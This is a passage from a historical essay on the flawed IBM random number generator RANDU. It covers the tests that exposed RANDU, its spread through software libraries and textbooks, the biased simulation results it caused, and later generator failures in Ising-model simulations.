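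The choice of outputs matters as much as the size of the cells. RANDU passed when Learmonth and Lewis left gaps between the three outputs instead of taking them in a row. It also passed on consecutive triples after they shuffled its outputs, using one RANDU sequence to pick entries from a table of 128 numbers and another to refill the table. They did not conclude that shuffling had repaired RANDU, because they could not tell how shuffling had affected the lattice structure.

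A pass therefore rules out only the defects that the test has the power to detect. Even so, the Texas pair test rejected 125 generators, many of them far too regular for ordinary use. RANDU's pass was correct for pairs, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence that RANDU was fit for simulations that use three numbers at a time.

### Stronger tests and their limits

In *Statistical Evaluation of Multiplicative Congruential Generators with Modulus 2³¹−1* (1978), a later study for the US Navy, RANDU failed tests on runs and pairs as well as triples. Fishman and Moore examined eight multipliers that other researchers had recommended. They included RANDU, which was already notorious, to check that their tests could detect a bad generator.

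They used 100 samples of 200,000 observations for each multiplier, about 20 times the usual sample in Texas. Their pair test had 128 divisions per side instead of 32 or 16, and their runs test counted upward and downward runs separately. The triples test used the same 4,096 cells as in 1973.

The larger gain in power probably came from how Fishman and Moore combined the samples, because small deviations that a tester would dismiss in one sample become visible when they recur in a hundred. They calculated a P-value for each sample, which is the probability that random numbers would give a result at least as extreme. They then tested whether the 100 P-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as a sound generator's should be. A generator whose P-values all fell between 0.2 and 0.4 would pass every individual test but fail this one.

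RANDU probably failed on pairs because each pair determines the next, even when the pairs do not overlap, as in the study. This dependence can change how much the counts vary from sample to sample, even if the pairs spread evenly over the square. The gaps between RANDU's lines cannot be responsible, because more than 200 lines cross each cell even with 128 divisions per side. RANDU still passed the frequency test, and Fishman and Moore noted that this might reflect either the test's poor power or a real evenness in single outputs. The second explanation is right for the full period, since RANDU produces each of its values once per period.

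They also added a combined test based on the best and worst of each sample's four results. This test raised serious doubts about three of the eight recommended multipliers, including 16,807, although none of them had failed as plainly as RANDU.

Even these tests had little power against milder lattice faults. Fishman and Moore ran them on eight more multipliers, which had the worst lattice structure for pairs among the 50 that Hoaglin studied in 1976, and found no obvious difference from the first eight. They compared the generators by the ratio of the longest to the shortest side of the lattice's unit cell, for which 1 is ideal and 2 was the customary limit. For pairs, the worst multiplier had a ratio of 27.91, while RANDU's was 1.00. For triples, none of the 16 multipliers exceeded 4.30, while RANDU's ratio was 1,819. Fishman and Moore offered two possible explanations for the similar test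 results. Their tests might not reliably detect faults as small as those of the 16 multipliers, or the customary limit might be stricter than necessary.

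## The late 1960s to 1999: how RANDU spread and why it stayed in use

### IBM's package and its copies

IBM distributed RANDU in its Scientific Subroutine Package, and the routine spread with the package. Wesleyan Computing Center's *Scientific Subroutine Package (SSP)* (1973), a guide for users at an American university, describes Version III of the package as a collection of more than 250 Fortran subroutines for statistics and mathematics. IBM called the subroutines "computational building blocks" for users to combine with their own programs. IBM's manual printed their code, so anyone with a copy could read RANDU's multiplier or type the routine into another computer.

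RANDU was in Version II by 1967, but the date of its first release is uncertain. Deley's *Computer Generated Random Numbers* (1991) gives 1963, and Park and Miller give the early 1960s. IBM didn't announce the System/360 until 1964, so 1963 looks too early for a routine designed around that machine's 32-bit words.

IBM also wrote a smaller version of RANDU for the 1130, a small computer with 16-bit words. A blog post, *Delicate tracings from a terrible PRNG*, reproduces the code from the fifth edition of IBM's *1130 scientific subroutine package programmer's manual* (1970). The code uses a multiplier of 899 and a modulus of 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Every odd seed belongs to one of two cycles of 8,192 numbers. One run of the job-shop simulation that IBM described in 1959, which needed 5,000 random numbers, would have used more than half of a cycle.

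The new multiplier did not remove RANDU's defect. Since 899 is 7 × 2⁷ + 3, its square is 49 × 2¹⁴ + 6 × 899 − 9. Dividing 49 × 2¹⁴ by the modulus leaves 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and this is still true after multiplication by any odd number. Three successive outputs therefore satisfy

xₙ₊₂ = 6xₙ₊₁ − 9xₙ + 16,384 mod 32,768

From a seed of 1, the first output is 899, and the equation gives 6 × 899 − 9 + 16,384 = 21,769 for the second, which matches the sequence in the blog post. After division by 32,768, the triples lie on at most 16 planes, with the same spacing as RANDU's 15 planes. The last line of the post's code divides by 32,727 instead. If IBM's manual uses the same divisor, ten numbers in each cycle are slightly above 1.

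In July 1973 the staff at Wesleyan described how they had moved Version III to a DECSystem-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computer. They replaced RANDU because it was "machine-specific", and their guide does not mention the defect. Programs could still call RANDU by name, but the numbers now came from the DEC system's own generator. The staff kept the original on tape in a file named RANDU.IBM. To check the new version, they ran IBM's sample programs and compared the results with those in IBM's manual. The comparison could show that they had copied the package faithfully, but not that IBM's routines were sound.

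DEC's customers shared programs through users' libraries, and a second such library holds the guide, *Scientific Subroutine Package (SSP)*. Because of substitutions like Wesleyan's, the name RANDU does not prove that a program used IBM's arithmetic. For example, the National Weather Service's *Subroutine RANDU* (1992) specifies an odd seed of up to nine digits. Such a seed would suit IBM's generator, but the calling instructions alone do not show which generator the subroutine used.

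### Fortran libraries from DEC to Intel

DEC included RANDU in the Fortran library for VMS, the operating system of its VAX computers. Deley reports that DEC abandoned it in 1978 in favour of a generator called MTH$RANDOM. By 1991 RANDU had disappeared from the documentation, but it was still in the library. Programs passed it the seed as two 16-bit integers, a practice left over from DEC's earlier PDP-11 computers.

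Compaq bought DEC in 1998, and its Fortran manual of September 1999 documented RANDU again. In a Fortran compiler guide dated 8 July 2026, Intel (2026) still explains how to call RANDU. The seed is still in two parts, the multiplier is still 2¹⁶ + 3, and the entry contains no warning. An undated manual page on the website of a Japanese accelerator laboratory, *RANDU (I1, I2, X)*, has almost the same wording and the same worked example.

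Intel's entry gives the modulus as 2³² instead of 2³¹, but the defect is the same with either, because the 2³² term that drops out in deriving RANDU's equation is a multiple of both. The worked example seems to use 2³¹ anyway. For seed parts of 4 and 6, it gives 0.00054932. If the first part is the upper half of the seed, the seed is 4 × 65,536 + 6, or 262,150. RANDU's next number is then 1,179,666, and dividing that by 2³¹ gives 0.00054932.

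### Textbooks in the 1980s

For their 1988 article, Park and Miller reviewed more than 50 computer science textbooks that contained at least one random number generator, and judged most of the generators unsatisfactory. Payne's 1982 simulation textbook and Nyhoff and Leestma's 1985 scientific programming textbook both presented RANDU as the generator of choice. Gottfried's 1985 book on Pascal programming recommended a smaller version for 16-bit microprocessors. This version's multiplier, like RANDU's, was a power of two plus 3, and its modulus was 2¹⁵, so it could produce at most 8,192 numbers before repeating.

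Park and Miller presented these books as selected examples, so their article does not show how many of the 50 recommended RANDU. Textbooks also spread other weak generators. Grogono's 1978 Pascal textbook included one with a period of only 65,536, and Park and Miller knew of no published tests suggesting that its output was adequately random. They found the same generator in four other recent textbooks and called it "something of an emerging standard" in books for undergraduates.

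### The replacement of 1969

A better generator for the same IBM machines had been available since 1969, when Lewis, Goodman and Miller published one in the *IBM Systems Journal* and reported on their tests of it and experience with it. It used the multiplier 16,807 and the prime modulus 2³¹ − 1. Park and Miller considered those early tests relatively weak. By 1988 the generator had also passed much stronger ones, though not always with the best possible scores.

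The replacement was harder to program than RANDU. Multiplying 16,807 by the previous number can give a product 46 bits long, and the program needs all of it to find the remainder. RANDU can let the upper part of the product overflow. Lewis and colleagues solved the problem with a routine in System/360 assembly language, which was fast but would not run on other kinds of computer.

In 1979 Schrage published a way to do the calculation in an ordinary programming language, with every step fitting in 32-bit integers. The program divides the previous number by 127,773, which is the whole-number part of the modulus divided by 16,807. It then multiplies the remainder by 16,807 and subtracts 2,836 times the quotient. If the result is negative, it adds the modulus. Starting from 1,000,000, the quotient is 7 and the remainder is 105,589, so the next number is 16,807 × 105,589 − 2,836 × 7, or 1,774,614,471.

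By 1988 the generator had reached users of the IMSL subroutine library, the simulation language SLAM II and PRIMOS, the operating system of Prime computers. But some programmers had adopted its multiplier, 16,807, without its modulus. A Pascal system for Prime computers combined that multiplier with RANDU's modulus, 2³¹, even though PRIMOS supplied the correct generator. This combination has a period of about 268 million, half of RANDU's. The statistical package SAS used the same combination and shuffled the output.

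### Knuth's warnings

Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* was the best-known source of advice on generators. Its volume on random numbers first appeared in 1969. Knuth called RANDU "really horrible" in the second edition (1981) and "truly horrible" in the third (1998). Markowsky (2014), in *The Sad History of Random Bits*, quotes Knuth's remark that "most of the world's scientific computing centers" had used RANDU for more than a decade.

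Knuth also told readers to check the subroutine library of every computer installation in their organisation and to replace the generators with good ones. He added, "Try to avoid being too shocked at what you find."

Some programmers followed Knuth's recommendations. In *URAND*, Malcolm and Moler offered a generator in standard Fortran. It worked out a suitable modulus for the user's computer on the first call and chose its other constants as Knuth had suggested. Malcolm and Moler invited readers to run their favourite statistical tests and report the results. Park and Miller credited Knuth with making computer scientists aware that random number generation mattered in many parts of their field.

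The 1980s textbooks show how limited this influence was. Payne's book came out only a year after Knuth's second edition and may have been largely finished by then, but Nyhoff and Leestma still recommended RANDU four years after that edition.

### Explanations for RANDU's persistence

Markowsky argues that people used RANDU out of trust, because many who did not know the theory assumed that nobody would put a generator into use without careful thought. This is plausible for the early years, when RANDU came with a large package from the computer's maker, but Markowsky cites no accounts from users. Trust in IBM also cannot explain why programmers preferred RANDU to a replacement published in IBM's own journal, or why Grogono's generator spread through textbooks without a computer maker's backing.

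Ease of copying better explains why textbooks printed RANDU. Park and Miller give a typical Fortran version with only two lines. The first multiplies the seed by 65,539 and lets the product overflow. If the result is negative, the second adds 2,147,483,647 and then 1. It adds 2³¹ in two steps because 2³¹ is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. Park and Miller complained that the code's purpose was obscure and that it worked only on certain machines. But it fitted easily on a textbook page, whereas the replacement had no portable version until 1979.

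Short code was also easy to get wrong. A Fortran textbook by Smith (1985) used similar lines with the multiplier 16,807 but left out the final 1. Park and Miller ran this version from 150 different seeds, and every sequence ended in a cycle of 21,729, 11,330 or 9,181 numbers. Students who copied the two lines would have got plausible-looking fractions with no sign of the error.

Compatibility is the reason for keeping RANDU that has the best direct evidence. Deley wrote that RANDU would always remain in the VMS library "to support any old programs which still use it". Simulation users wanted repeatable sequences to check for errors and, as L'Ecuyer notes, to compare two systems using the same random numbers. A new generator would change the results of an old program even if the program was correct.

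DEC kept RANDU's arithmetic, although it could have kept old programs running by putting its new generator behind the old name, as the staff at Wesleyan did. This suggests that DEC also wanted those programs to reproduce their old results. Reproducing old results was a sensible reason to keep RANDU in a library, but it does not explain why textbook authors recommended RANDU to students, who had no old results to reproduce.

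Another explanation is that simulation users did not read the journals that carried the warnings. Greenberger's note and MacLaren and Marsaglia's paper both appeared in publications of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. IBM had noted in 1959 that such papers reached few computer users, and a physicist or engineer who called RANDU from a program had little reason to look for them. This explanation is weaker for the 1980s, because Knuth's book had named RANDU by then and computing textbook writers were among the people most likely to know the book.

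A warning in the documentation would have reached more users, because they had to look up how to call the routine. Berkeley included such a warning in its documentation for the UNIX operating system, which described the low bits of numbers from a generator called rand as not very random. This did not fix rand, but programmers who read the warning knew to avoid those bits.

IBM also had a way to notify its customers. Its August 1967 catalogue of System/360 programs provided for a list of corrections and revisions and a list of deleted programs (IBM, 1967). It is unclear whether IBM ever used these lists for RANDU, but it did not remove RANDU from Version III, since Wesleyan's copy included it. A notice could have reached customers who ordered the package from IBM, but it would have missed many other users, such as students with a textbook and programmers using DEC's library.

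Users also had little reason to suspect RANDU because its results usually looked reasonable. It passed the routine tests, and many calculations did not depend on how its consecutive triples were distributed, although researchers later showed that some simulations were wrong. Park and Miller recall folklore about choosing seeds, such as the advice to use at least five digits and make the last one odd. A user who believed that some seeds were unlucky could respond to a strange result by changing the seed, but RANDU's triples fall on the same 15 planes whatever the seed. It is hard to say how often this happened, because people who never noticed an error left no record of it.

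### Was RANDU undetected for years?

By 1965, specialists had published the defect in a generator of the same design as RANDU, and by 1973 they had shown RANDU itself failing. RANDU's fault is often described as having gone undetected for years, but this is not true of specialists.

Most users probably missed the warnings about RANDU, though the evidence is indirect. Knuth's remark about the world's computing centres shows how widely people used RANDU, but not what they knew about it. The textbooks of 1982 and 1985 are stronger evidence, because their authors had to choose a generator and would hardly have recommended one they knew to be bad. If people who wrote about programming had missed the warnings, many of their readers probably had too.

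DEC stopped recommending RANDU in 1978 but deliberately left it in its library, so neither description fits DEC. The risk was that later programmers would find the routine without learning why DEC had stopped recommending it. Readers of Intel's 2026 entry for RANDU are in that position.

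## 1974 to 1981: what RANDU did to simulation results

### Calculations that use outputs in threes

RANDU's defect does the most harm in calculations that use three successive outputs at a time, for example to pick a position in a box or a direction in space. But averages over single outputs look good, Young (2001) reports in an earlier version of the physics course note on RANDU.

For triples, the size of the error depends on the calculation. Suppose a program estimates the volume of a ball that just fits inside a cube, as in IBM's 1959 example of an irregular solid. The ball fills π/6 of the cube, or 52.36%. Eleven of RANDU's 15 planes cut the ball. Adding the areas of the 11 circular slices and multiplying by the distance between planes gives 52.57%. If the program calculated π from this share, its estimate would settle at about 3.154 instead of 3.142 as it used more points.

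An error of this size is easy to miss because, with 10,000 points, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 1%, more than twice the error from RANDU.

For some shapes, the volume estimate is useless. The points where the fractional part of 9u − 6v + w lies between 1/4 and 3/4 fill exactly half the cube, but RANDU never produces any of them, so the estimated volume is zero. Nobody would choose that region in practice, but a user who knew only that RANDU was defective could not have told whether a particular result was off by a fraction of a percent or by much more.

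### The ideal gas

Robert Coldwell's *Correlational Defects in the Standard IBM 360 Random Number Generator*, published in the *Journal of Computational Physics* in February 1974, dealt with the correlation function of an ideal gas. The particles of an ideal gas exert no forces on each other, so a program can simulate one by placing each particle at random in a box. The correlation function is the number of pairs at each separation divided by the number expected if the positions were independent. For an ideal gas it should equal 1 at every separation, which makes the gas a good test of a generator.

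The plane equation determines what happens if three successive RANDU outputs give each particle its position. Take a box with sides of length 1 whose opposite faces are joined, as is common in such simulations. Neighbouring planes are d = 0.092 apart, so any two particles closer together than that must lie on the same plane. This crowds particles together at short distances and leaves too few pairs at distances just under d. At a separation r, the correlation function is

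(d/2r) × (1 + 2k)

where k is the number of whole gaps between planes that fit into r. The result is a sawtooth instead of a flat line:

| Separation | Ideal gas | Positions from RANDU |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.09 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 0.18 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 0.19 | 1 | 1.21 |

This error would show up even in a small simulation. Among 1,000 particles, about 17 pairs should be closer than 0.02, but RANDU would give about 58. A physicist simulating a gas with forces between the particles, where nobody knows the correlation function in advance, could easily have mistaken the excess for a short-range attraction.

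### A directional bias at Karlsruhe

Borgwaldt and Brandl (1981), in *Evidence of Significant Bias in an Elementary Random Number Generator*, traced a wrong physical result to RANDU. They worked at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, West Germany, where Brandl was using a modified version of the Monte Carlo program KAMCCO to follow neutrons through a material. The material's properties along the z axis differed from those across it, so Brandl expected the neutrons to behave differently in the z direction. But the results also differed markedly between x and y, which nothing in the physical model could explain.

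The two researchers first suspected coding errors, especially in the assembly-language versions of their generators, and the effects of cutting off digits. After some searching they found the cause in the routine that picked random directions, which was very sensitive to RANDU's weakness. The routine produced a vector of length 1 in four steps:

1. Take one RANDU output and stretch it to the range from −1 to 1. This is z.
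2. Take two more outputs in the same way for x and y.
3. If the point (x, y) lies outside a circle of radius 1, throw the pair away and repeat step 2. About 78.5% of pairs pass.
4. Rescale x and y so that the whole vector has length 1.

With a sound generator the recipe is correct. Each coordinate of a random direction in space is evenly spread between −1 and 1, so its average size, ignoring the sign, should be 0.5. Borgwaldt and Brandl wrote a short program to measure these averages and ran it in four versions. Each version made 10 runs of 100,000 vectors. The average errors over the 10 runs, in percent, were:

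| Case | Change to the routine | x | y | z |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | None | +0.49 | +0.15 | −0.62 |
| B | Draw z after x and y | +0.62 | +0.13 | −0.62 |
| C | Discard one output after z | +0.50 | +0.16 | −0.61 |
| D | Discard one output before z | +0.19 | −0.19 | +0.03 |

The error in z in case A is about ten times the roughly 0.06% that chance would typically produce in a ten-run average. In all ten runs, x was too large and z was too small.

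Borgwaldt and Brandl called errors of about this size "much more than can be tolerated". They could detect these errors because their samples were large. With 1,000 vectors, chance would typically shift each average by 1.8%, enough to hide a bias of 0.6%.

### Why one discarded output helped

The z values are biased even though each comes from a single RANDU output, and single outputs are evenly spread. The bias arises because the program moves on to the next vector's z only after it has accepted a pair (x, y), so z always comes straight after a pair inside the circle.

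If u and v are the outputs behind the accepted pair, the next output is 6v − 9u with the whole-number part removed. This quantity is evenly spread between 0 and 1 over the full square of possible pairs, but the program keeps only the pairs inside the circle, which makes values near the middle of the range slightly too common. Those values give a z close to 0. Averaging over every point in the circle gives a z that is 0.64% too small, close to the 0.62% that Borgwaldt and Brandl measured.

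Because all the vectors have length 1, if z is too small, x and y must be larger to make up the difference. The same calculation predicts that they will be too large by about 0.32% on average, which matches the average of the two errors in case A.

In case D, the program discards the first output after the accepted pair and uses the next one for z. That output still depends on the pair, as the fractional part of 27v − 54u, but the larger coefficients make it cycle through its full range many more times within the circle. The missing corners therefore have little effect, and z has almost no error.

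Case C tested a suggestion from a colleague, E. Gelbard, to choose z separately from x and y. The program discards the output between z and the x that follows it. This breaks up the three outputs that belong to one vector, but the next vector's z still comes straight after an accepted pair. This link between one vector and the next, which Borgwaldt and Brandl noticed, explains why the errors barely changed.

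Case B adds little evidence about z. Its errors in z match those of case A to within 0.003 percentage points in every run, because the two programs soon start using the same RANDU outputs for z.

Discarding output in case D did not remove all of the bias. The gap between x and y was 0.38 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.34 in case A. Borgwaldt and Brandl thought some of the bias might have shifted to y, but said they would need a much more detailed analysis to confirm it.

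The likely cause is the repeated draw in step 3. After the program rejects a pair, the next output becomes the new x. Rejected pairs come from the corners of the square, where RANDU's equation has the opposite effect and makes values of x near −1 and 1 slightly too common. This should make x about a quarter of a percent too large and y too small by about the same amount, which is close to the measured errors. Case D discards an output only before this loop, so it cannot help. To remove the error, the program would also have to discard an output after each rejected pair.

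The first thing Brandl had noticed in the neutron results was also a difference between x and y. The remedy in case D would therefore have corrected z but left much of that difference in place.

### What the Karlsruhe researchers had believed

Borgwaldt and Brandl knew that specialists had found faults in standard generators, and they cite Coveyou and Macpherson's 1967 paper on the spectral test. But they write that, like many other practitioners, they had believed only sophisticated mathematics could reveal an established generator's faults. They expected any effect on a straightforward application to be smaller than the ordinary statistical error.

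This suggests another reason RANDU stayed in use, besides users not hearing the warnings. A user could know that generators of this kind had a regular structure and still reasonably think it would not affect a practical calculation, which was true for many calculations.

They published their finding as a general warning because other work on reactor safety relied on random number generators. Some researchers estimated the chance of a system failure by simulating combinations of component faults. Others replaced a slow safety program with a simple approximate formula and fed it thousands of randomly chosen inputs. Errors in such work might be harder to notice than the one in the neutron run, which had broken an obvious symmetry.

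Borgwaldt and Brandl also questioned the main argument for simple generators, which was speed. They wrote that most realistic Monte Carlo programs spend only a very small part of their computing time generating random numbers, so a slower and more complicated generator would add little to the running time.

### How many published results were wrong?

There is no known correction or retraction attributed to RANDU, although nobody seems to have searched the literature systematically. Borgwaldt and Brandl report errors for their test program but not for the neutron calculation itself, and do not identify any earlier published result as wrong.

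Even so, writers often repeat that RANDU made many research results from the early 1970s suspect. The usual source is the 1992 edition of *Numerical Recipes*, a handbook of scientific computing by Press and colleagues. A reader's comment under *A Million Random Digits* (2006), a post on a security blog, quotes the handbook's passage on RANDU. According to the comment, the passage calls RANDU "infamous" and comes from a section on why users should be suspicious of generators supplied with a computer system. This is good advice for someone about to run a simulation, but it does not establish how many past simulations went wrong.

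Marsaglia had warned of "bad, but unrecognized, results" in 1968, before the handbook appeared. But his warning applied to every generator that multiplies and keeps the remainder, and most of the 20 years it covered came before RANDU existed. Markowsky writes that people used RANDU in all sorts of simulations, including some for designing nuclear weapons and reactors. He hopes its weaknesses caused no serious problems, and gives no example of a damaged result.

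The suspicion is therefore much better documented than any count of wrong papers, but it is still reasonable because so many people were exposed to the fault. Hoaglin (1975), in *Implementing and Documenting Random Number Generators*, thought any computer with 32-bit words was likely to have RANDU. Hoaglin and David Andrews had also reviewed the 1973 volumes of two leading statistics journals and found that a fifth of the papers used simulation.

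But exposure to a flawed generator does not show that a result was wrong, and some researchers took precautions. At Los Alamos, Wood and Lado (1971), in *Monte Carlo Calculation of Normal and Abnormal Diffusion in Ehrenfest's Wind-Tree Model*, simulated a particle bouncing between square obstacles, called trees, scattered over a plane. They used several generators with a lattice structure, though not RANDU. Because they knew that others had criticised such generators, they swapped them between parts of the program and looked for changes in the results.

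They also compared their estimates of the share of the area that the trees leave free with the exact values. For example, if the trees may overlap and their areas add up to half of the whole area, about 60% of it stays free. The estimates agreed with the exact values, and swapping the generators made no large difference. A lattice structure can evidently be harmless when the multiplier is good and the calculation does not line up with the planes.

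In *Random Numbers* (1988), a message to an online programming forum, Purdue University statistician Herman Rubin recalls a similar comparison that exposed an error in a colleague's simulation about 15 years earlier. A statistical test that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them 7% of the time. The colleague noticed the error only because the correct rate was known from theory. Combining the program's random numbers with RAND's table of random digits removed the error. Rubin does not name the generator, so his story is not evidence against RANDU. Neither is *Effects of the Random Number Generator on Computer Simulations* (1985), which attributes a disagreement between two physics results to a different generator.

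### Why nobody can count the wrong papers

A count would require a list of papers that used RANDU, but many papers did not name their generator. Hauck and Anderson looked at 1,198 papers published in five major statistics journals in 1975, 1978 and 1981. Of these, 18% included simulation results, and only 44% of those specified the generator even partially. Readers of the remaining papers, roughly 120 of them, could not tell where the random numbers came from.

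In 1975, Hoaglin and Andrews recommended that researchers plan and report simulations as carefully as other statistical experiments. Hauck and Anderson's survey suggested that researchers had generally ignored this advice, according to *A Survey of Reporting Practices of Computer Simulation Studies in Statistical Research* (Harwell, Kohli and Peralta-Torres, 2018).

Some authors may not have known which generator they were using. Hoaglin notes that the July 1973 manual for the IMSL library did not identify the generator behind one of its routines, so users had to read the assembly code to find out. A later edition identified it. Because of substitutions like Wesleyan's, even a paper that named RANDU would not establish which generator was used.

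Someone with a reliable list of papers would still need the programs to tell how RANDU affected the results. Cases A and D at Karlsruhe used the same generator, seed and method of generating directions, and differed only by a single discarded output, yet one had a large error in z and the other had almost none. A published description of a simulation would rarely mention a discarded output.

Programs of the period were stored on cards and tape, and journals seldom printed them, so the code for most papers is probably lost. In the Karlsruhe report, however, Borgwaldt and Brandl printed the Fortran code for all four versions of their test, including the seed (1), so anyone can still repeat it.

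## After RANDU: better validation and the faults it still missed

By the mid-1990s, developers had three main ways to check a generator. They could calculate how its outputs are arranged, compare the program's output with a known correct value, or run a battery of statistical tests.

### Theory and known answers

The prime modulus 2³¹ − 1 allows more than two billion multipliers, and over 534 million of them give the full period. Park and Miller describe how specialists narrowed these down to a handful that also did well on theoretical measures such as the spectral test and worked in 32-bit arithmetic. Park and Miller settled on 16,807 but thought they might well prefer another multiplier after a few more years of testing.

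The spectral test uses only the multiplier and the modulus, so it cannot reveal mistakes in the program that implements the generator. *A Comparative Study of Some Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues, 1993) reports that the generator with multiplier 16,807 repeats after only 32 numbers if a 32-bit computer runs it in single-precision arithmetic. The spectral test gives this version the same result as a correct one.

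A known-answer check catches such mistakes. Park and Miller's generator, started from a seed of 1, must reach 1,043,618,065 after 10,000 steps. The run passes through values as high as 2,147,483,531, close to the maximum, so a program that can overflow will almost certainly do so. Park and Miller wanted programmers to test their code "for correctness, not randomness". The published tests of the generator already apply to any correct implementation, and programmers should throw away an incorrect one.

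The check cannot show that the generator is good, because a correct copy of RANDU would pass it even though its triples fall on 15 planes.

### Test batteries

Marsaglia collected 15 tests in a package called DIEHARD. According to Marsaglia's *Instructions for using DIEHARD*, the user supplied a file of at least 80 million random bits, and a fast PC of the time took about 10 minutes to test it. He kept only one standard test, the runs test. He had found it very effective, although Learmonth and Lewis had dismissed it in 1973.

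By 2007 DIEHARD ran in a few seconds, and L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007), in *TestU01*, considered its samples too small for its tests to be demanding. Their library has three main batteries, SmallCrush, Crush and BigCrush. BigCrush contains 106 tests and uses about 275 billion numbers per run. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, reports that a generator with RANDU's multiplier and modulus failed 125 of the 144 tests in Crush.

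L'Ecuyer and Simard warn that no battery of tests can guarantee a generator for every simulation. In their view, bad generators fail simple tests, while good ones fail only tests that are hard to devise or impractical to run. Physicists had already found a simulation that acted as such a test.

### Wrong answers on a solved model

In the Ising model, a simplified magnet, each point on a grid holds a spin that points up or down. The energy is lower when neighbouring spins point the same way. Physicists knew the exact energy of the two-dimensional model but not of the three-dimensional one.

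Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators* recounts that Alan Ferrenberg of the University of Georgia wanted to simulate the three-dimensional model with a newer generator. He first tried his program on the two-dimensional model and got the wrong energy. When he switched to a generator with well-known defects, the result came much closer to the exact value.

*Monte Carlo simulations* (Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong, 1992) reported the problem that December. Murdoch (1993) summarised its figures in *Re: Nonrandom Random Numbers?*, a post to a statistics newsgroup. The simulations used a grid of 16 × 16 spins, with 5 to 10 runs of 10 million updates each. They compared a generator with known defects, the one Park and Miller recommended with multiplier 16,807, with four newer ones. The newer ones included R250, which combines the outputs from 103 and 250 places back, and a subtract-with-carry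 generator that Marsaglia had helped to invent.

The researchers also compared three ways of updating the spins. The Wolff algorithm flips one connected cluster at a time, the Swendsen–Wang algorithm divides the whole grid into clusters, and the Metropolis algorithm considers single spins. The errors below are in standard errors, the typical size of a chance deviation:

| Algorithm | Multiplier 16,807 | R250 | Subtract-with-carry |
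|---|---|---|---|
| Wolff | within 1 | at least 3 | at least 3 |
| Swendsen–Wang | no clear error | 6 | 4 |
| Metropolis | more than 13 | no clear error | no clear error |

With the Wolff algorithm, all four newer generators gave biased results, and the largest error was about 100 standard errors.

In *Physical Tests for Random Numbers in Simulations* (1994), Vattulainen, Ala-Nissila and Kankaala repeated the Wolff simulation with 10 million samples. The exact energy is 1.45312 in their units. The generator with multiplier 16,807 gave 1.45309, while R250 gave 1.45509, which is only 0.14% too high but 28 standard errors from the exact value. With 10,000 samples, chance alone would typically have caused an error of that size, so a run that short would not have exposed R250.

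In the 1993 comparison by Vattulainen and colleagues, R250 was among the three best generators overall, and their tests found no correlations in any of its 31 bits. James wrote in *Good Generators Give Wrong Answers* (1993) that until a month or two earlier, people had believed the new types of generator were better in every way, and that confidence in results had rested mainly on the absence of counterexamples.

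### How one cluster affected the next

Ferrenberg and his colleagues suspected correlations between bits. But Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues (1993), in *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, found none that could explain the errors. The cause turned out to involve the way the Wolff algorithm builds a cluster:

1. The program picks a spin at random. Neighbours that point the same way become candidates for the cluster.
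2. For each candidate, it draws a random number. If the number is below 0.586 (at the temperature used here), the candidate joins and its own matching neighbours become candidates.
3. When no candidates are left, the program flips the whole cluster and starts another.

A cluster usually stops growing because the program has rejected the last few candidates, so the random numbers just before it stops tend to be high. *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators* (Mertens and Bauke, 2004) points out that the algorithm itself causes this, so it happens with any generator. A sound generator still has to produce evenly spread numbers for the next cluster.

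R250 does not do this. It makes each new number by comparing two earlier outputs bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If both outputs come from the end of a cluster, their leading bits are probably both 1. The new number then probably starts with 0, which makes it small, so the program accepts the next candidate too often and the clusters come out too large.

Shchur and Blöte, in *Cluster Monte Carlo*, use a simpler model to show how the end of one process can affect the next. A walker moves right as long as the leading bit is 0 and stops when it is 1. Suppose the generator combines the outputs from 2 and 5 places back. The previous walk ended with a 1, so if the next four bits are all 0, the fifth combines that 1 with a 0 and must be 1. The walk therefore always stops there, whereas with a fair coin, one walk in 32 would continue past the fifth bit.

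The earlier tests missed the fault because the related outputs were too far apart. One of the 1993 bit-level tests could detect correlations between numbers up to about 50 places apart, but R250's rule uses outputs from as far back as 250 places. In 1994 Vattulainen and colleagues averaged blocks of successive numbers and recorded whether each average was above one half. R250 passed with short blocks and began to fail when the blocks reached about 251 numbers.

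The errors also depended on the size of the grid. Shchur and Blöte found the largest errors where the average cluster contained about as many spins as the generator's longest lag, which for R250 meant a 22 × 22 grid. They had seen no errors in earlier work on grids larger than 256 × 256.

The congruential generator avoids these errors because its multiplier is large. Even if the last number is certain to lie between 0.586 and 1, multiplying by 16,807 stretches that range over almost 7,000 units, so the fractional part, which becomes the next number, is almost perfectly evenly spread. Mertens and Bauke found that a multiplier of just 5 almost eliminated the errors of a generator similar to R250.

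RANDU's directional bias at Karlsruhe had a similar origin, because the coefficients 6 and −9 in its equation were too small to remove the effect of selecting pairs.

### Testing the generator and the simulation together

No generator in the 1992 comparison was best for all three algorithms. Ferrenberg and his colleagues concluded that researchers must test an algorithm together with its generator, "regardless of the tests which the generator has passed". Even using R250 only with single-spin updates would not have been safe. Schmid and Wilding (1995), in *Errors in Monte Carlo simulations using shift register random number generators*, used such updates on a different magnetic model and found a 20% asymmetry in a distribution, which they traced to a generator of R250's type.

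L'Ecuyer and Simard agree that a test should ideally imitate the quantity a simulation is meant to estimate, but say a general-purpose package cannot do this. That leaves much of the testing to users.

Most simulations have no exact answer for users to check their results against. If Ferrenberg had started in three dimensions, he might have published a slightly wrong energy with a small error bar. A longer run would only have narrowed the error bar around the wrong value.

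Once researchers understood the fault, they found ways to detect it without knowing the exact answer. Shchur and Blöte suggest running the simulation twice, replacing every random number x with 1 − x in the second run. With R250, the error changes sign, so the two results disagree. But this method fails if a program uses only every third number from a generator like R250, because the main remaining relation then links four bits instead of three, and the error, though much smaller, keeps its sign in both runs. *A new test for random number generators* instead uses equations that the averages in a two- or three-dimensional Ising simulation must satisfy.

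Changing the generator, as Wood and Lado did in 1971, is simpler and works for any simulation, but it is reliable only if the generators do not share a fault. Someone who compared two of the newer generators in 1992 would have had two biased results.

### Generators in current scientific software

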